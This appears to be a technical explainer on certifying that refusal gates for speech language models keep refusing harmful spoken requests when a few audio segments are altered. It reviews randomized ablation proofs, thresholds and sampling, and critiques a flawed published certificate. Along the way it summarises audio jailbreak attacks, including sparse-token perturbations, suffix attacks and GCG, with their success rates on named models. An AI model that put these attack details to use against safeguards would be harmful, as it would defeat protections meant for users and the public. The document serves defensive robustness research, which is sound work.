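# Certifying that speech models still refuse when a few segments of the audio are altered

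## Speech models, refusals and what a certificate promises

A speech model is a language model that takes recorded speech as input and replies in text or synthesised speech. Voice assistants increasingly run on these models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but some users try to get an answer anyway by altering the recording. Strange sounds in a few short stretches of an otherwise ordinary recording may be enough.

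Since the late 2010s, computer vision researchers have been able to prove, for some image classifiers, that no change below a stated size will alter the label of a given picture. Such a proof is called a certificate. A certificate for a speech model would prove that the model still refuses a particular harmful recording after any alteration to, say, three of its sixty segments. No one appears to have published a certificate for exactly this case. The nearest ones cover images, text prompts, multimodal filters and audio classification, and applying them to spoken requests requires some new derivation.

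### From sound to reply

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) names three standard parts of a speech model: an audio encoder, a projector that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how sound moves through one such system, the openly released model Qwen3-Omni. The example here is a 4.8-second recording, which makes the numbers easy to follow.

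A recording starts as a waveform, a long list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. Qwen3-Omni uses 16,000 numbers per second, or 76,800 for the whole clip. The software uses these numbers to compute a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. The table gets a new column every 10 milliseconds, so the clip has 480 columns. Each column summarises 25 milliseconds of sound, so neighbouring columns overlap. Convolution layers shorten the table eightfold, and the audio encoder, a neural network with about 0.6 billion parameters, turns the result into 60 vectors. Each vector, usually called an audio token or a frame, corresponds to roughly 80 milliseconds of the original sound. The language model, which the Qwen Team call the Thinker, takes in these vectors together with any written instruction and produces its reply one token (a word or a piece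 of a word) at a time. A smaller component, the Talker, produces the spoken version.

The running example is a harmful spoken request that lasts 4.8 seconds. It is cut into d = 60 segments of 80 milliseconds, one for each audio token. Each segment holds 1,280 samples of the waveform and is shorter than most words. At 150 words a minute, a word and the pause after it take about 400 milliseconds, or five segments.

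The argument does not depend on segments being 80 milliseconds long, but the segment counts do. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives about 160 milliseconds per frame for the newer model, so the same clip would have 30 segments. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces a frame every 40 milliseconds, which would make 120 segments, before a further module compresses the frames to one per second. A certificate for "three segments" therefore means little without the segment length. Segments also match tokens less exactly than these counts suggest, because encoders mix information over time.

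### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help, and it can usually be recognised from its opening words. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, examined stored replies from Qwen2.5-Omni, the predecessor of Qwen3-Omni. All 300 refusals opened with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Because the openings differ so consistently, they can be used to estimate how likely a model is to refuse before it has written anything. Foo and Lee add up the probabilities the model gives to refusing openers such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", do the same for compliant openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and subtract the logarithm of the second total from that of the first. On harmful spoken requests, the difference averaged 6.85 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which corresponds to odds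 of roughly 900 to one in favour of a refusing opener.

That lean depends mostly on the language model. Foo and Lee lowered the measure by 7.10 when they removed one learned pattern of activity from a middle layer of the language model in Qwen2.5-Omni, but by only 0.013 when they removed the corresponding pattern where the audio enters. A pattern they fitted only on written prompts worked almost as well on spoken ones. They conclude that the outcome depends on that layer, but not that the model computes its refusal there. Someone who can alter only the recording has to change the outcome by changing what the language model receives.

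Models vary considerably in how often they refuse unaltered harmful requests. Foo and Lee measured refusal rates of 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 87% for DeSTA2.5, 83% for Ultravox, 68% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 60% for Voxtral. They left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its training should have led it to refuse. It can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak has worked, because a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether each reply opened with a phrase from a list of refusals, and also had a separate model judge whether it gave real help. With no attack at all, 95% of LLaMA-Omni's replies to harmful recordings did not open with a refusal phrase, yet the judge counted only 49% as compliance. Anyone who wants to prove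 something about refusal therefore has to choose first between these two definitions.

### Why surviving known attacks proves little

Developers usually support a defence by attacking it and reporting how often the attacks still succeed. *SARSteer* (2025), a method that steers a speech model internally towards refusal, is typical. It cut the success rate of one kind of optimised perturbation on Qwen2-Audio from 24.4% to 6.0%. It also cut the success rate of a request-rewriting attack on Kimi-Audio from 58.0% to 10.0%, measured on 50 samples. These are real improvements against particular attacks, but they put no limit on how often a different attack might succeed.

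In ordinary 16-bit audio, each of the 1,280 numbers in a segment can take 65,536 values, so a single segment has about 10^6165 possible contents. A million tests that all end in refusal cover a negligible fraction of them. The tests are also not a random sample, because they come from attack methods already known at the time, and the next attacker will know the defence and try something else.

Defences tested only against known attacks have often failed against later ones. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, recall that one family of defences for text models looked for gibberish, because early automated jailbreaks consisted of it. Attackers then wrote programs that generate natural-looking text, which the filters missed. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) notes that in earlier work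 on images, stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that rested on tests alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each one, and broke all of them fully or substantially. It also criticises the habit of testing new defences on a fixed collection of old jailbreak prompts.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call most defences "best response" strategies because each answers a particular attack, while an attacker needs only one attack that no existing defence stops. This imbalance may be worse for speech models, where Luo and colleagues describe the attacks as mature and the defences as limited and reactive.

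### What a certificate adds

A certificate begins with the set of alterations instead of with an attack. Write x for the recording, S(x) for the set of all recordings that an attacker could make from x under some stated limit, and G for the procedure that decides whether to refuse. A certificate for x is then a proof that

G(x′) = refuse, for every x′ in S(x).

The procedure refuses any x′ in S(x), however the attacker finds it. The attacker may know the model's parameters, have unlimited computing power, and use a method that nobody has invented yet.

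Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard example for images. They add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy, and take the most common label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified the correct label for 49% of pictures against every change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. This limit is small, since shifting one colour value of one pixel by half its range would reach it. Each certificate covers one input, and a method's score is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds, here 49%. For harmful recordings, the corresponding score is the certified refusal rate.

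Some certificates hold with certainty, but those based on random sampling, such as Cohen and colleagues', hold with a stated confidence, because a finite number of samples can only estimate the result of the full vote.

Cullen and colleagues doubt that certificates, as people now present them, improve security much, and two of their objections bear directly on refusals. The first is that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is certified on every input. Likewise, a procedure that refuses every request would have a certified refusal rate of 100% for any set of alterations, but it would be useless. The certified refusal rate is therefore informative only alongside the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the procedure refuses. The second objection is that certificates can help an attacker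 by showing where a search for a successful alteration would be wasted. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### One decision in front of the model

The proof needs a decision with few possible values, but a speech model replies in free text. Two refusals may share hardly any words, and a slight change in the sound may change a reply's wording but not its substance. Putting a gate in front of the model solves this. The gate takes in the recording and either refuses, in which case the user gets a fixed refusal and the model never answers, or lets the request through to the model, which answers from the full recording.

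The gate uses a base model to classify whether audio contains a request that should be refused. The base model can be the speech model itself or a smaller safety filter. In designs that take a vote, the gate makes many versions of the recording, hides some segments or adds noise in each, and runs the base model once on each version. Each run is called a pass. Ablation means hiding part of the recording so that the output cannot depend on it. The gate refuses if the share of versions classified as refusable reaches the refusal threshold, τ. A threshold of one half makes this a majority vote. The gate uses the ablated versions only to make this decision, so they do not reduce the quality of answers to accepted requests. The procedure takes extra time and blocks some harmless requests.

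A proof about the gate carries over to the whole system. If the gate refuses every recording in S(x), none of them reaches the model, so it doesn't matter how easily the model would have complied. This requires that the gate and the model receive the same recording, and that the model not start to answer until the gate has decided. The alternative is to filter the output. The Qwen Team mention that a safety filter can intervene on the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. A proof is harder for an output filter, because an alteration of one segment has by then passed through the whole model and could have changed any word of the text.

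Gates without certificates already exist. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built one, *AudioGuard*, with two parallel paths. One classifies the waveform directly and picks up sounds that a transcript would lose, such as gunfire or a child's voice. The other transcribes the speech and passes the text to a language model fine-tuned to detect fraud, harassment and other categories of harm. Rules with fixed thresholds then combine the scores into an action such as allow or block. Across seven test sets, AudioGuard was right 87.1% of the time on average, against 74.0% for Gemini 3, 67.2% for GPT-Audio and 57.5% for Qwen3-Omni, all prompted to act as judges. These figures are not comparable with refusal rates, because a judgement on speech counted as right only if both the sound and the content were judged correctly.

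AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on a local machine, while Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds over the internet. The Qwen Team reports a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before Qwen3-Omni's first sound. A single pass through a gate can therefore take several times as long as the model needs to start talking, and a certificate usually needs more than one pass.

### Only one direction needs proof

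Certificates for image classifiers protect every label equally. A gate that accepts or refuses requests has a simpler task, since attackers want harmful requests accepted and have little reason to want harmless ones refused. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the first certificates for the safety of text prompts, reason that a user with an innocent question gains nothing by making it look dangerous. They therefore prove only that harmful prompts stay flagged, and measure how often safe prompts get through.

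Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state the problem formally in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They call one of two classes "sensitive", and only inputs in that class need a guarantee. Their examples include malware filters and spam filters, where a spammer tries to make spam pass for ordinary mail and never the opposite. Speech has exceptions, because someone who plays a sound near another person's microphone might well want to make the assistant refuse, as a nuisance. A one-sided certificate does not protect against that, but a needless refusal does far less damage than an answered weapons request.

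Dropping the second direction frees the designer of a gate to set the threshold τ somewhere other than one half. With a lower τ, the gate refuses on weaker evidence, so an attacker has to change the result on more of the versions to get a harmful request accepted. Pfrommer and colleagues note that as the threshold moves in favour of the sensitive class, the classifier approaches one that certifies everything in that class and gets everything in the other class wrong. The best compromise lies somewhere before that point and has to be found by measurement.

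One-sidedness also avoids a problem that Cullen and colleagues describe. An ordinary classifier can certify the wrong label for an input that an attacker has already altered. A one-sided gate certifies only refusals, so it gives no assurance about the requests it lets through.

A certificate cannot make up for a base model that misses a harmful request in unaltered audio. The set S(x) of recordings an attacker may submit includes the unaltered recording x, so if the gate lets x through, the proof fails. The certified refusal rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which the gate refuses unaltered harmful recordings, and that rate depends on the base model.

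In Kumar and colleagues' method, the certified rate on harmful prompts equals the safety filter's accuracy on the same prompts without any attack, so they needed no adversarial prompts to compute it. The rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier. DistilBERT's rate might be lower on requests in another style, since they had trained it on 400 harmful prompts from the same collection. Differences between base models matter even more for speech. Voxtral refused 60% of harmful recordings in Foo and Lee's test. A gate with the same refusal rate could not certify the other 40%, whatever the method of proof, and a gate based on LLaMA-Omni could certify almost none of the harmful requests.

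### What the attacker may change

The certificate's guarantee depends on S(x). Four choices define S(x): how many segments the attacker can alter, whether those segments are adjacent, how the sound in them may change, and how loud the change may be.

The most general limit on the number of altered segments lets the attacker choose any r of the 60, anywhere in the clip, and change each one in any way. A narrower limit allows only a run of m adjacent segments, as when a single burst of noise covers part of a sentence. An intermediate limit allows several runs. The number of possible choices of segments differs greatly between these limits.

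| Alteration | Running example | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered segments | r = 3 (240 ms in all) | 34,220 |
| Scattered segments | r = 6 (480 ms) | 50,063,860 |
| Scattered segments | r = 15 (1.2 s) | about 53 trillion |
| One run | m = 3 (240 ms) | 58 |
| One run | m = 15 (1.2 s) | 46 |
| Two runs | 3 segments each (480 ms in all) | 1,540 |

A gate can check 58 placements one by one but not 53 trillion, so a proof for scattered segments has to work without trying them all. Such a proof covers more, because a certificate for six scattered segments also holds for one run of six and for two runs of three, while a certificate for one run of six does not protect against two separate runs of three. Real sounds can also start in the middle of a segment. A 240-millisecond burst that does so touches four segments, so protecting against bursts of that length requires m = 4.

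Within an altered segment, the attacker may overlay sound on the speech or replace the speech. If loudness has no limit, the two are equivalent, because the attacker can always overlay the difference between the new sound and the old. If loudness is limited, a replacement can remove words that a quiet overlay would leave audible.

A certificate that covers more altered segments is not always better. Suppose a request is harmful because of one word, and an attacker could swap that word for a harmless one by replacing five segments. The resulting harmless request is in S(x), so a gate with a certificate for r = 5 has to refuse it. The proof is still valid, but S(x) is too large for every request in it to have the same meaning. Three segments hold a short word at most, while fifteen hold about three words, which is enough to make many harmful requests harmless. A gate that can certify r = 15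 for such requests will therefore necessarily refuse some harmless ones.

Inserted sound needs its own set of allowed changes, because counting altered segments overstates the change. If an attacker adds 80 milliseconds at the start, everything after it moves along by one position, and nearly all 60 segments differ from the original even though the recording still contains the full request. Kumar and colleagues define three such sets for text, from least to most general: a suffix after the prompt, a block of tokens anywhere within it, and single tokens at arbitrary places. Adding sound at the end of a recording is the audio version of the suffix. Fang and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this type, AdvWave, which succeeded for 45% of harmful recordings on Qwen3-Omni and 4% on Qwen2.5-Omni.

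A certificate may or may not limit how loud the alterations can be. A limit suits attackers who want to escape notice, and much of the work on images assumes a similar one, such as Cohen and colleagues' budget of 0.5. But attackers who speak to an assistant on their own device don't need to hide the alterations. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about text, where jailbreaks often consist of conspicuous nonsense. A certificate without a loudness limit is safer because it covers both quiet and loud alterations. It also fits the definition of an altered segment as one whose sound the attacker may change in any way. No set of alterations that limits the number of altered segments covers changes to the whole clip or to the wording of the request.

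Fang and colleagues report that their attack on Qwen3-Omni succeeded for 86%, 67% and 38% of harmful recordings when they limited updates to 25%, 10% and 5% of the audio tokens. The rate was 87% without a limit and zero without an attack. They used 100 recordings, made from 50 requests in two synthetic voices, and had full access to the model's parameters. Their clips averaged 60 audio tokens, as in the running example, so the three shares correspond to 15, 6 and 3 segments.

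These shares apply to each step of the optimisation, and the choice of tokens can change between steps, so the finished perturbation may cover much more of the clip. The figures are therefore not success rates for r = 15, 6 and 3. Fang and colleagues also took perturbations optimised over the whole recording and cut them down to a quarter of the tokens. Those succeeded 1% of the time, but a perturbation cut down afterwards is weaker than one designed from the start for a few fixed segments, and they report no test of the latter. The added sound was also fairly quiet. At the 25% setting, the original speech had more than a hundred times its energy. No one has yet measured what an attacker could do with three fixed segments and no limit on loudness.

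## Removing random segments and taking a vote

If an attacker alters three segments of a recording, a judgement made without those segments is unaffected. The altered segments are unknown, but the gate can leave out a large random part of the recording many times and count how often the base model still detects a request it should refuse. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned this idea into a certificate for images. The certificate applies almost unchanged to scattered segments of audio.

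### The procedure and the proof

The gate picks k of the d segments uniformly at random and runs the base model on only those segments. It repeats this with new selections and refuses if the base model classifies more than half of them as refusable. Levine and Feizi did the same with pixels, and trained their base model on ablated images so that it could handle the missing pixels.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and p(x) for the share of all C(d, k) possible selections on which the base model judges recording x refusable. Now suppose an attacker turns x into x′ by altering r segments. A selection that contains none of the altered segments gives the base model exactly the same input as before, so the answer is the same. A selection that contains at least one of them may give a different answer, and the proof assumes the worst, which is that every such answer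 flips from refusable to harmless. Exactly C(d − r, k) selections avoid all r altered segments. The share of selections that the attacker can affect is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

and the attacker cannot lower the share of refusable versions by more than that:

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ.

If p(x) − Δ > 1/2, the majority still favours refusal for every x′ that differs from x in at most r segments.

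Δ does not depend on where the altered segments are or what they contain, so one calculation covers all 34,220 ways to place three altered segments in the running example, at any loudness. However, the proof needs one strong assumption, that hidden segments have no effect on the base model's answer.

Suppose the gate keeps 12 segments of the 60-segment clip. Of the roughly 1.4 trillion possible selections, about 707 billion, or 50.5%, avoid any given three segments, so Δ is 0.495. If the base model classifies every version of the unaltered clip as refusable, at least 50.5% of the versions stay refusable after the attack, so the gate still refuses.

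### What the method achieved on images

Levine and Feizi's main test used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When they kept 45 pixels, they classified 96.7% of the test pictures correctly and certified a median of 8 pixels, meaning that for at least half of the pictures, no change to any 8 pixels can overturn the correct label. Keeping 5 pixels left too little to recognise, and accuracy fell to 32%. Keeping 100 raised accuracy to 98.8% but cut the median certificate to 4 pixels, because more versions then contain an altered pixel. By the formula, even a unanimous vote with 45 pixels could certify at most 11. The best attack they tried on the same classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels, far more than the median of 8 certified.

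On ImageNet, they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels and certified predictions against changes to a median of 16 pixels. Accuracy was 61%, against 76% for the same kind of network without protection. Among the pictures whose correct label they could certify, the median was 33 pixels, close to 34, the maximum the formula gives when the vote is unanimous. A better network could therefore have improved the certificates for those pictures very little, because the counting argument set the limit.

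The certificate also depends on how the gate hides segments. A concurrent method replaced the discarded pixels with random colours instead of marking them as missing, and its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to lost information, because the base model can no longer tell real pixels from random ones. They encoded missing pixels in a way that could not be mistaken for any colour. When they used the dataset's average grey instead, the certificate on MNIST shrank by only about one pixel, since that grey is rare in real digits. A speech gate that fills hidden segments with silence might do worse than one that uses a separate marker, because pauses are common in speech.

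Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a cleverer proof could not certify more from the same vote, at least for the single most likely label and without further knowledge of the base model. For any number of altered pixels larger than the certified one, they construct a base model that fits everything known about the vote and still lets the attacker win or force a tie. Their condition differs from Levine and Feizi's only in that it rounds the estimated shares to values the vote can actually take, and they found the difference negligible on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

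By estimating the runner-up label's share of the vote directly, they raised the proportion of ImageNet pictures certified against 5 altered pixels from 58.6% to 60.8%. A gate with two answers gets no such benefit, because the runner-up's share is always 1 − p. Other refinements have also been modest. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) list median MNIST certificates of 8 pixels for Levine and Feizi, 10 for Jia and colleagues, and 13 for their own classifier, which takes no vote. They found their classifier hard to train on anything much more complicated than MNIST.

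The result of Jia and colleagues is also a reason to be cautious about formulas that subtract less than Δ. *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate for text classifiers, multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and requires p − γΔ > 0.5. The factor is meant to capture how reliably the system recovers a text's meaning. A factor below 1 is sound only if it holds for every text the attacker could produce, which an average measured on sample texts cannot establish.

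### How little of the clip a majority vote may hear

No one appears to have published certificates of this kind for spoken requests, but the formula gives their limits directly. Assume a perfect base model, one that recognises the harmful request in every version of the unaltered clip, so that p = 1. The majority condition then requires that more than half of all selections avoid the altered segments. For three altered segments, the share that avoids them is

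(60 − k)(59 − k)(58 − k) / (60 × 59 × 58).

If three of the 60 segments are altered, the probability that k randomly kept segments include none of them is 0.505 for k = 12 and 0.474 for k = 13. This probability must exceed one half, so the gate can keep at most 12 segments, or 0.96 seconds scattered in 80-millisecond pieces across a 4.8-second clip. With six altered segments it can keep at most 6. With fifteen it can keep at most 2, which is 160 milliseconds of audio and too little to judge a request from.

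As a rule of thumb, the number of segments kept times the number altered must stay below about 0.69 d, or 41 here. Images get better results because a picture has tens of thousands of pixels and a network can often recognise it from 2% of them. Cutting the recording into finer segments does not give audio the same advantage. With 120 segments of 40 milliseconds, an attacker who alters the same 240 milliseconds alters six segments, and the gate may again keep only 12, which now contain half as much sound as before.

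### Lowering the threshold

A gate that only has to certify refusals need not wait for a majority. With a threshold of τ, the proof is the same up to the last step, where the condition becomes

p(x) − Δ ≥ τ.

Then p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ ≥ τ, and the gate refuses every x′. A lower τ allows a larger Δ, so the gate can keep more of the recording. The table gives the largest number of segments, out of 60, that a gate with a perfect base model can keep.

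| Altered segments | Majority vote | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 54 | 59 |
| 3 | 12 | 31 | 46 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 15 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

This protection makes the gate more likely to refuse harmless requests. A harmless clip gets through only if the base model flags less than a share τ of its versions, while a harmful clip is certified only if the model flags at least τ + Δ. The two shares must therefore differ by more than Δ, whatever the threshold. If the gate keeps half the clip and protects against three altered segments, Δ is 0.881. With τ = 0.10, the base model then has to flag at least 98.1% of the versions of a harmful clip and fewer than 10% of those of a harmless one. It must judge each version from a random half of the recording, with gaps every few hundred milliseconds or less.

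Security detectors have used movable thresholds before. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) built a malware detector that deletes random bytes from a program file and takes a vote on the shortened versions. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the median certificate was 137 bytes. Shifting the threshold in favour of "malicious" raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy on the main dataset.

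Their method deletes elements and closes the gaps, so its proof also covers an attacker who inserts or removes elements, which Levine and Feizi's does not. If each element is deleted with probability q, then r insertions, removals or replacements lower the share by at most 1 − q^r. In the running example with q = 0.8, which keeps 12 segments on average, three edits lower the share by at most 0.488, so certifying a majority vote requires p to exceed 0.988. The certificate would then cover the insertion of three whole segments of noise, but not an insertion of 50 milliseconds, because that would move all later segment boundaries to different points in the speech.

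For text prompts, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a much lower threshold. They mask each token independently with probability β, ask a language model whether the remaining prompt is harmful, and certify r altered tokens when p − (1 − β^r) ≥ τ, where p is the probability that the model answers yes and τ is the threshold. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046, the average certificate on 50 harmful prompts was 1.8 tokens for a detector based on Llama-3-8B and 2.0 for one based on GPT-4o. Each prompt required a million passes. These settings allow a certificate of at most four tokens. The Llama-3 detector reached 3.94 when they repeated every request three times within the prompt.

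When Chen and colleagues raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5, the average fell to zero. For β = 0.1, this follows from arithmetic, because allowing for one altered token already subtracts 0.9 from p. A τ of 0.1 would therefore require p to be exactly 1, which no finite number of passes can show, and a τ of 0.5 would require p to be above 1. With a threshold of 0.000046, the detector treats a prompt as harmful if about 46 in a million masked versions look harmful. The researchers chose this threshold by checking a set of ordinary prompts, and they caution that the check does not independently estimate how often the detector would refuse harmless prompts.

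### When the harm rests on one word

The limits so far assume that the base model recognises the request in every version, even when the incriminating word is gone. Chen and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because if the harm in a prompt depends on K tokens, random masking sometimes hides all K, and a detector that needs to see at least one of them cannot reach p = 1.

The same reasoning applies to a spoken request that is harmful only because of one word, which spans five segments. Suppose, generously, that the base model flags every version that contains at least one of those segments, even a single 80-millisecond fragment, and no version that contains none. The figures below are for three altered segments.

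| Segments kept | Δ | p needed, majority | p needed, τ = 0.10 | p this base model reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.275 | above 0.775 | 0.375 | 0.421 |
| 12 | 0.495 | above 0.995 | 0.595 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.711 | impossible | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| 30 | 0.881 | impossible | 0.981 | 0.974 |

A majority vote fails for such a request at every possible k. It would succeed only if the evidence of harm covered at least 13 segments, or between two and three words. With τ = 0.10, a certificate is possible if the gate keeps 6, 12 or 20 segments, but at 30 the base model falls just short. Keeping more of the recording helps the attacker slightly more than it helps the base model. At 12 segments, the base model can miss only about 9% of all versions before the certificate fails, and recognising a word from one or two fragments is difficult.

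If the word that makes a request harmful spans three segments or fewer, this base model cannot certify refusal against three altered segments at any threshold, because the attacker can replace the whole word. A base model could escape these limits by using the rest of the sentence to flag versions in which the word is missing. But to flag "how do I build a ... at home", the gate would also have to refuse harmless questions, such as how to build a bookshelf at home.

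### Estimating the vote from samples

There are 1.4 trillion possible selections, too many to compute p exactly. The usual method is to draw n selections at random, count how many are refusable, and calculate a lower bound on p from that count. The standard choice, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the smallest value of p that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability α. This bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, and the certificate uses it in place of p.

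The lower bound has a simple formula when the model refuses all n sampled versions. If the true share of refused versions were p, the chance of n refusals in a row would be p^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives a lower bound of α^(1/n). For n = 100 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933, so even when all 100 sampled versions are refused, almost 7% of all versions could still not be refused.

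The gate that keeps 12 of 60 segments needs a lower bound above 0.9946 to certify a refusal against three altered segments by majority vote. That takes about 1,270 passes if all of them are refusable, and about 1,700 if one is not. The number is high mostly because keeping 12 segments is at the limit of what the formula allows. If the gate keeps 11 segments, 177 unanimous passes are enough, and if it keeps 10, 92 are enough. The gate that keeps half the clip with τ = 0.10 needs about 370. When fifteen segments may be altered and the gate keeps two, there are only 1,770 possible pairs. The gate could run all of them and have no sampling error, although each pair would provide very little information.

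The certificate for each clip has its own chance α of being wrong. With α = 0.001 and a thousand test clips, one false certificate would not be surprising. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 passes to find the leading label, then 10,000 separate passes to estimate its share of the vote, with α = 0.05. When they repeated the procedure on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 passes and α = 0.001, the median certificates did not change. A refusal gate can skip the first 1,000 passes because it has only one label to certify.

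### Running the gate on a live request

Certifying a test clip and deciding about a live one are different tasks. A developer certifies in the laboratory, starting from an unaltered harmful recording. The live gate receives one recording, which may have been altered, and only has to check whether its share of refusable versions reaches τ. *Robust and Accurate* (2022), on smoothed image classifiers, likewise separates certification, which needs many samples for a tight bound, from prediction, which takes less computation.

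The procedure that takes less computation introduces another error. Levine and Feizi warn that their certificate applies to the true vote over all selections and not necessarily to an estimate of it. Suppose a certificate guarantees that at least 10% of the versions of any altered clip are refusable. A live gate that draws 100 versions and refuses at 10 or more will let some of these clips through by chance, nearly half of them if the true share is exactly 10%. Lowering the live cut-off to 5 versions in 100 reduces the chance of a miss at that share to 2.4%. The share of refusable versions for harmless requests must then stay below 5%, and an attacker who submits the same recording repeatedly would still get through after about 42 attempts on average. Drawing 400 versions with a cut-off of 20 reduces the chance of a miss to about one in 10,000.

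Cohen and colleagues let their classifier abstain when the sampled vote is too close to call, and a gate can count an abstention as a refusal. But at a threshold as low as Chen and colleagues' 0.000046, only about one in 21,700 versions of a clip exactly at the threshold would be refused. The live gate would have to run tens of thousands of passes on every request to find even one or two.

A developer can also avoid sampling by fixing the selections in advance. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide an input's features into non-overlapping groups and train one model on each group. An altered feature can then change at most one vote. They certified predictions against changes to a median of 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 on both for the best version of randomized ablation.

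For the running example, the gate could put every seventh segment into the same group. This makes seven groups of eight or nine segments, each with one vote. Three altered segments can change at most three votes, so if all seven are for refusal on the unaltered clip, at least four remain and the majority holds. This takes seven passes instead of about 1,270, and the certificate has no margin of error. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting, because the gate makes the same selections each time. But each pass includes only eight or nine segments instead of the earlier 12, and a five-segment word reaches only five of the seven groups.

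With a lower threshold, the gate could use four groups of 15 segments and refuse if the base model flags any one. The refusal would be certified for three altered segments whenever the base model flags all four groups on the unaltered clip. Each group would contain at least one segment of any five-segment word. The gate would accept a harmless request only if the base model flagged none of the four groups.

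### A certificate for refusals that does not follow from its proof

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the closest published attempt to certify refusals by ablation, though for text. Their system leaves the fixed parts of a prompt intact, hides a random share of the user's tokens, and asks a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on such gaps whether to refuse. It repeats this for many random selections and takes a majority vote. They recommend keeping 70% of the tokens and report a median certificate of 8 altered tokens at that setting, but the formula above rules out a certificate that large when so many tokens are kept.

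They write ρ for the chance that a random selection misses every altered token, so ρ is 1 − Δ. In their proof, an attack can lower the winning answer's share by at most 1 − ρ and raise the other answer's share by at most the same amount, so the winning answer stays ahead if its original margin exceeds 2(1 − ρ). This is correct, and for two answers it is the same as Levine and Feizi's condition. But the theorem it is supposed to prove, and the algorithm that computes the certificates, require only a margin above 1 − 2ρ. That threshold is too low by exactly 1, the largest margin any vote can have. A later passage in the paper, on prompts where few tokens remain, uses the correct expression.

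The mistake is visible when no tokens are altered. Then ρ = 1, and the theorem requires only a margin above −1, which an answer that had lost the vote could satisfy. At 70% retention, a single altered token appears in 70% of all selections. Cheng and colleagues describe a base model that switches its answer whenever it sees a certain trigger token. With that model, one altered token turns a unanimous vote for refusal into 30% for and 70% against. The proven condition would require a margin above 1.4, so it cannot certify refusal against even one altered token, however long the prompt is.

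The same check works for the other retention rates. If the system keeps a share f of the tokens, ρ is at most (1 − f)^r for a prompt of any length, and a unanimous vote needs ρ to exceed one half. The last column of the table instead applies the mistaken condition, with the 100,000 samples and α of 0.001 that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Tokens kept | Reported median | Most the proof allows | Most the mistaken condition allows |
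|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 90 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 42 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 26 |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| 60% | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Every reported median is higher than the proof allows. At 50%, 60% and 70% retention, the medians also exceed what the mistaken condition could produce from that many samples, so the error in the theorem cannot be the only problem. Cheng and colleagues also report an average certificate of 14.6 tokens at 70% retention under one attack, about twice the maximum that either condition permits for any single prompt.

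The mistaken condition would be valid for a gate that refuses whenever any selection looks harmful, but Cheng and colleagues' system takes a majority vote. With two answers, a margin above 1 − 2ρ is the same as p − Δ > 0, the threshold rule with τ set to zero. This guarantees that at least one possible selection still leads to a refusal. A gate that relied on this guarantee would have to try every selection, and hardly any harmless prompt would pass.

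Their attack tests do not depend on the theorem. GCG, an automated attack, succeeded on 84.2% of prompts against the unprotected model and on 1.2% against theirs. To certify even one altered token, however, the system would have to keep less than half of the tokens, and to certify six it would have to keep less than about 11%. At those limits, the vote on the unaltered prompt would also have to be close to unanimous.

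## Keeping one stretch of audio at a time

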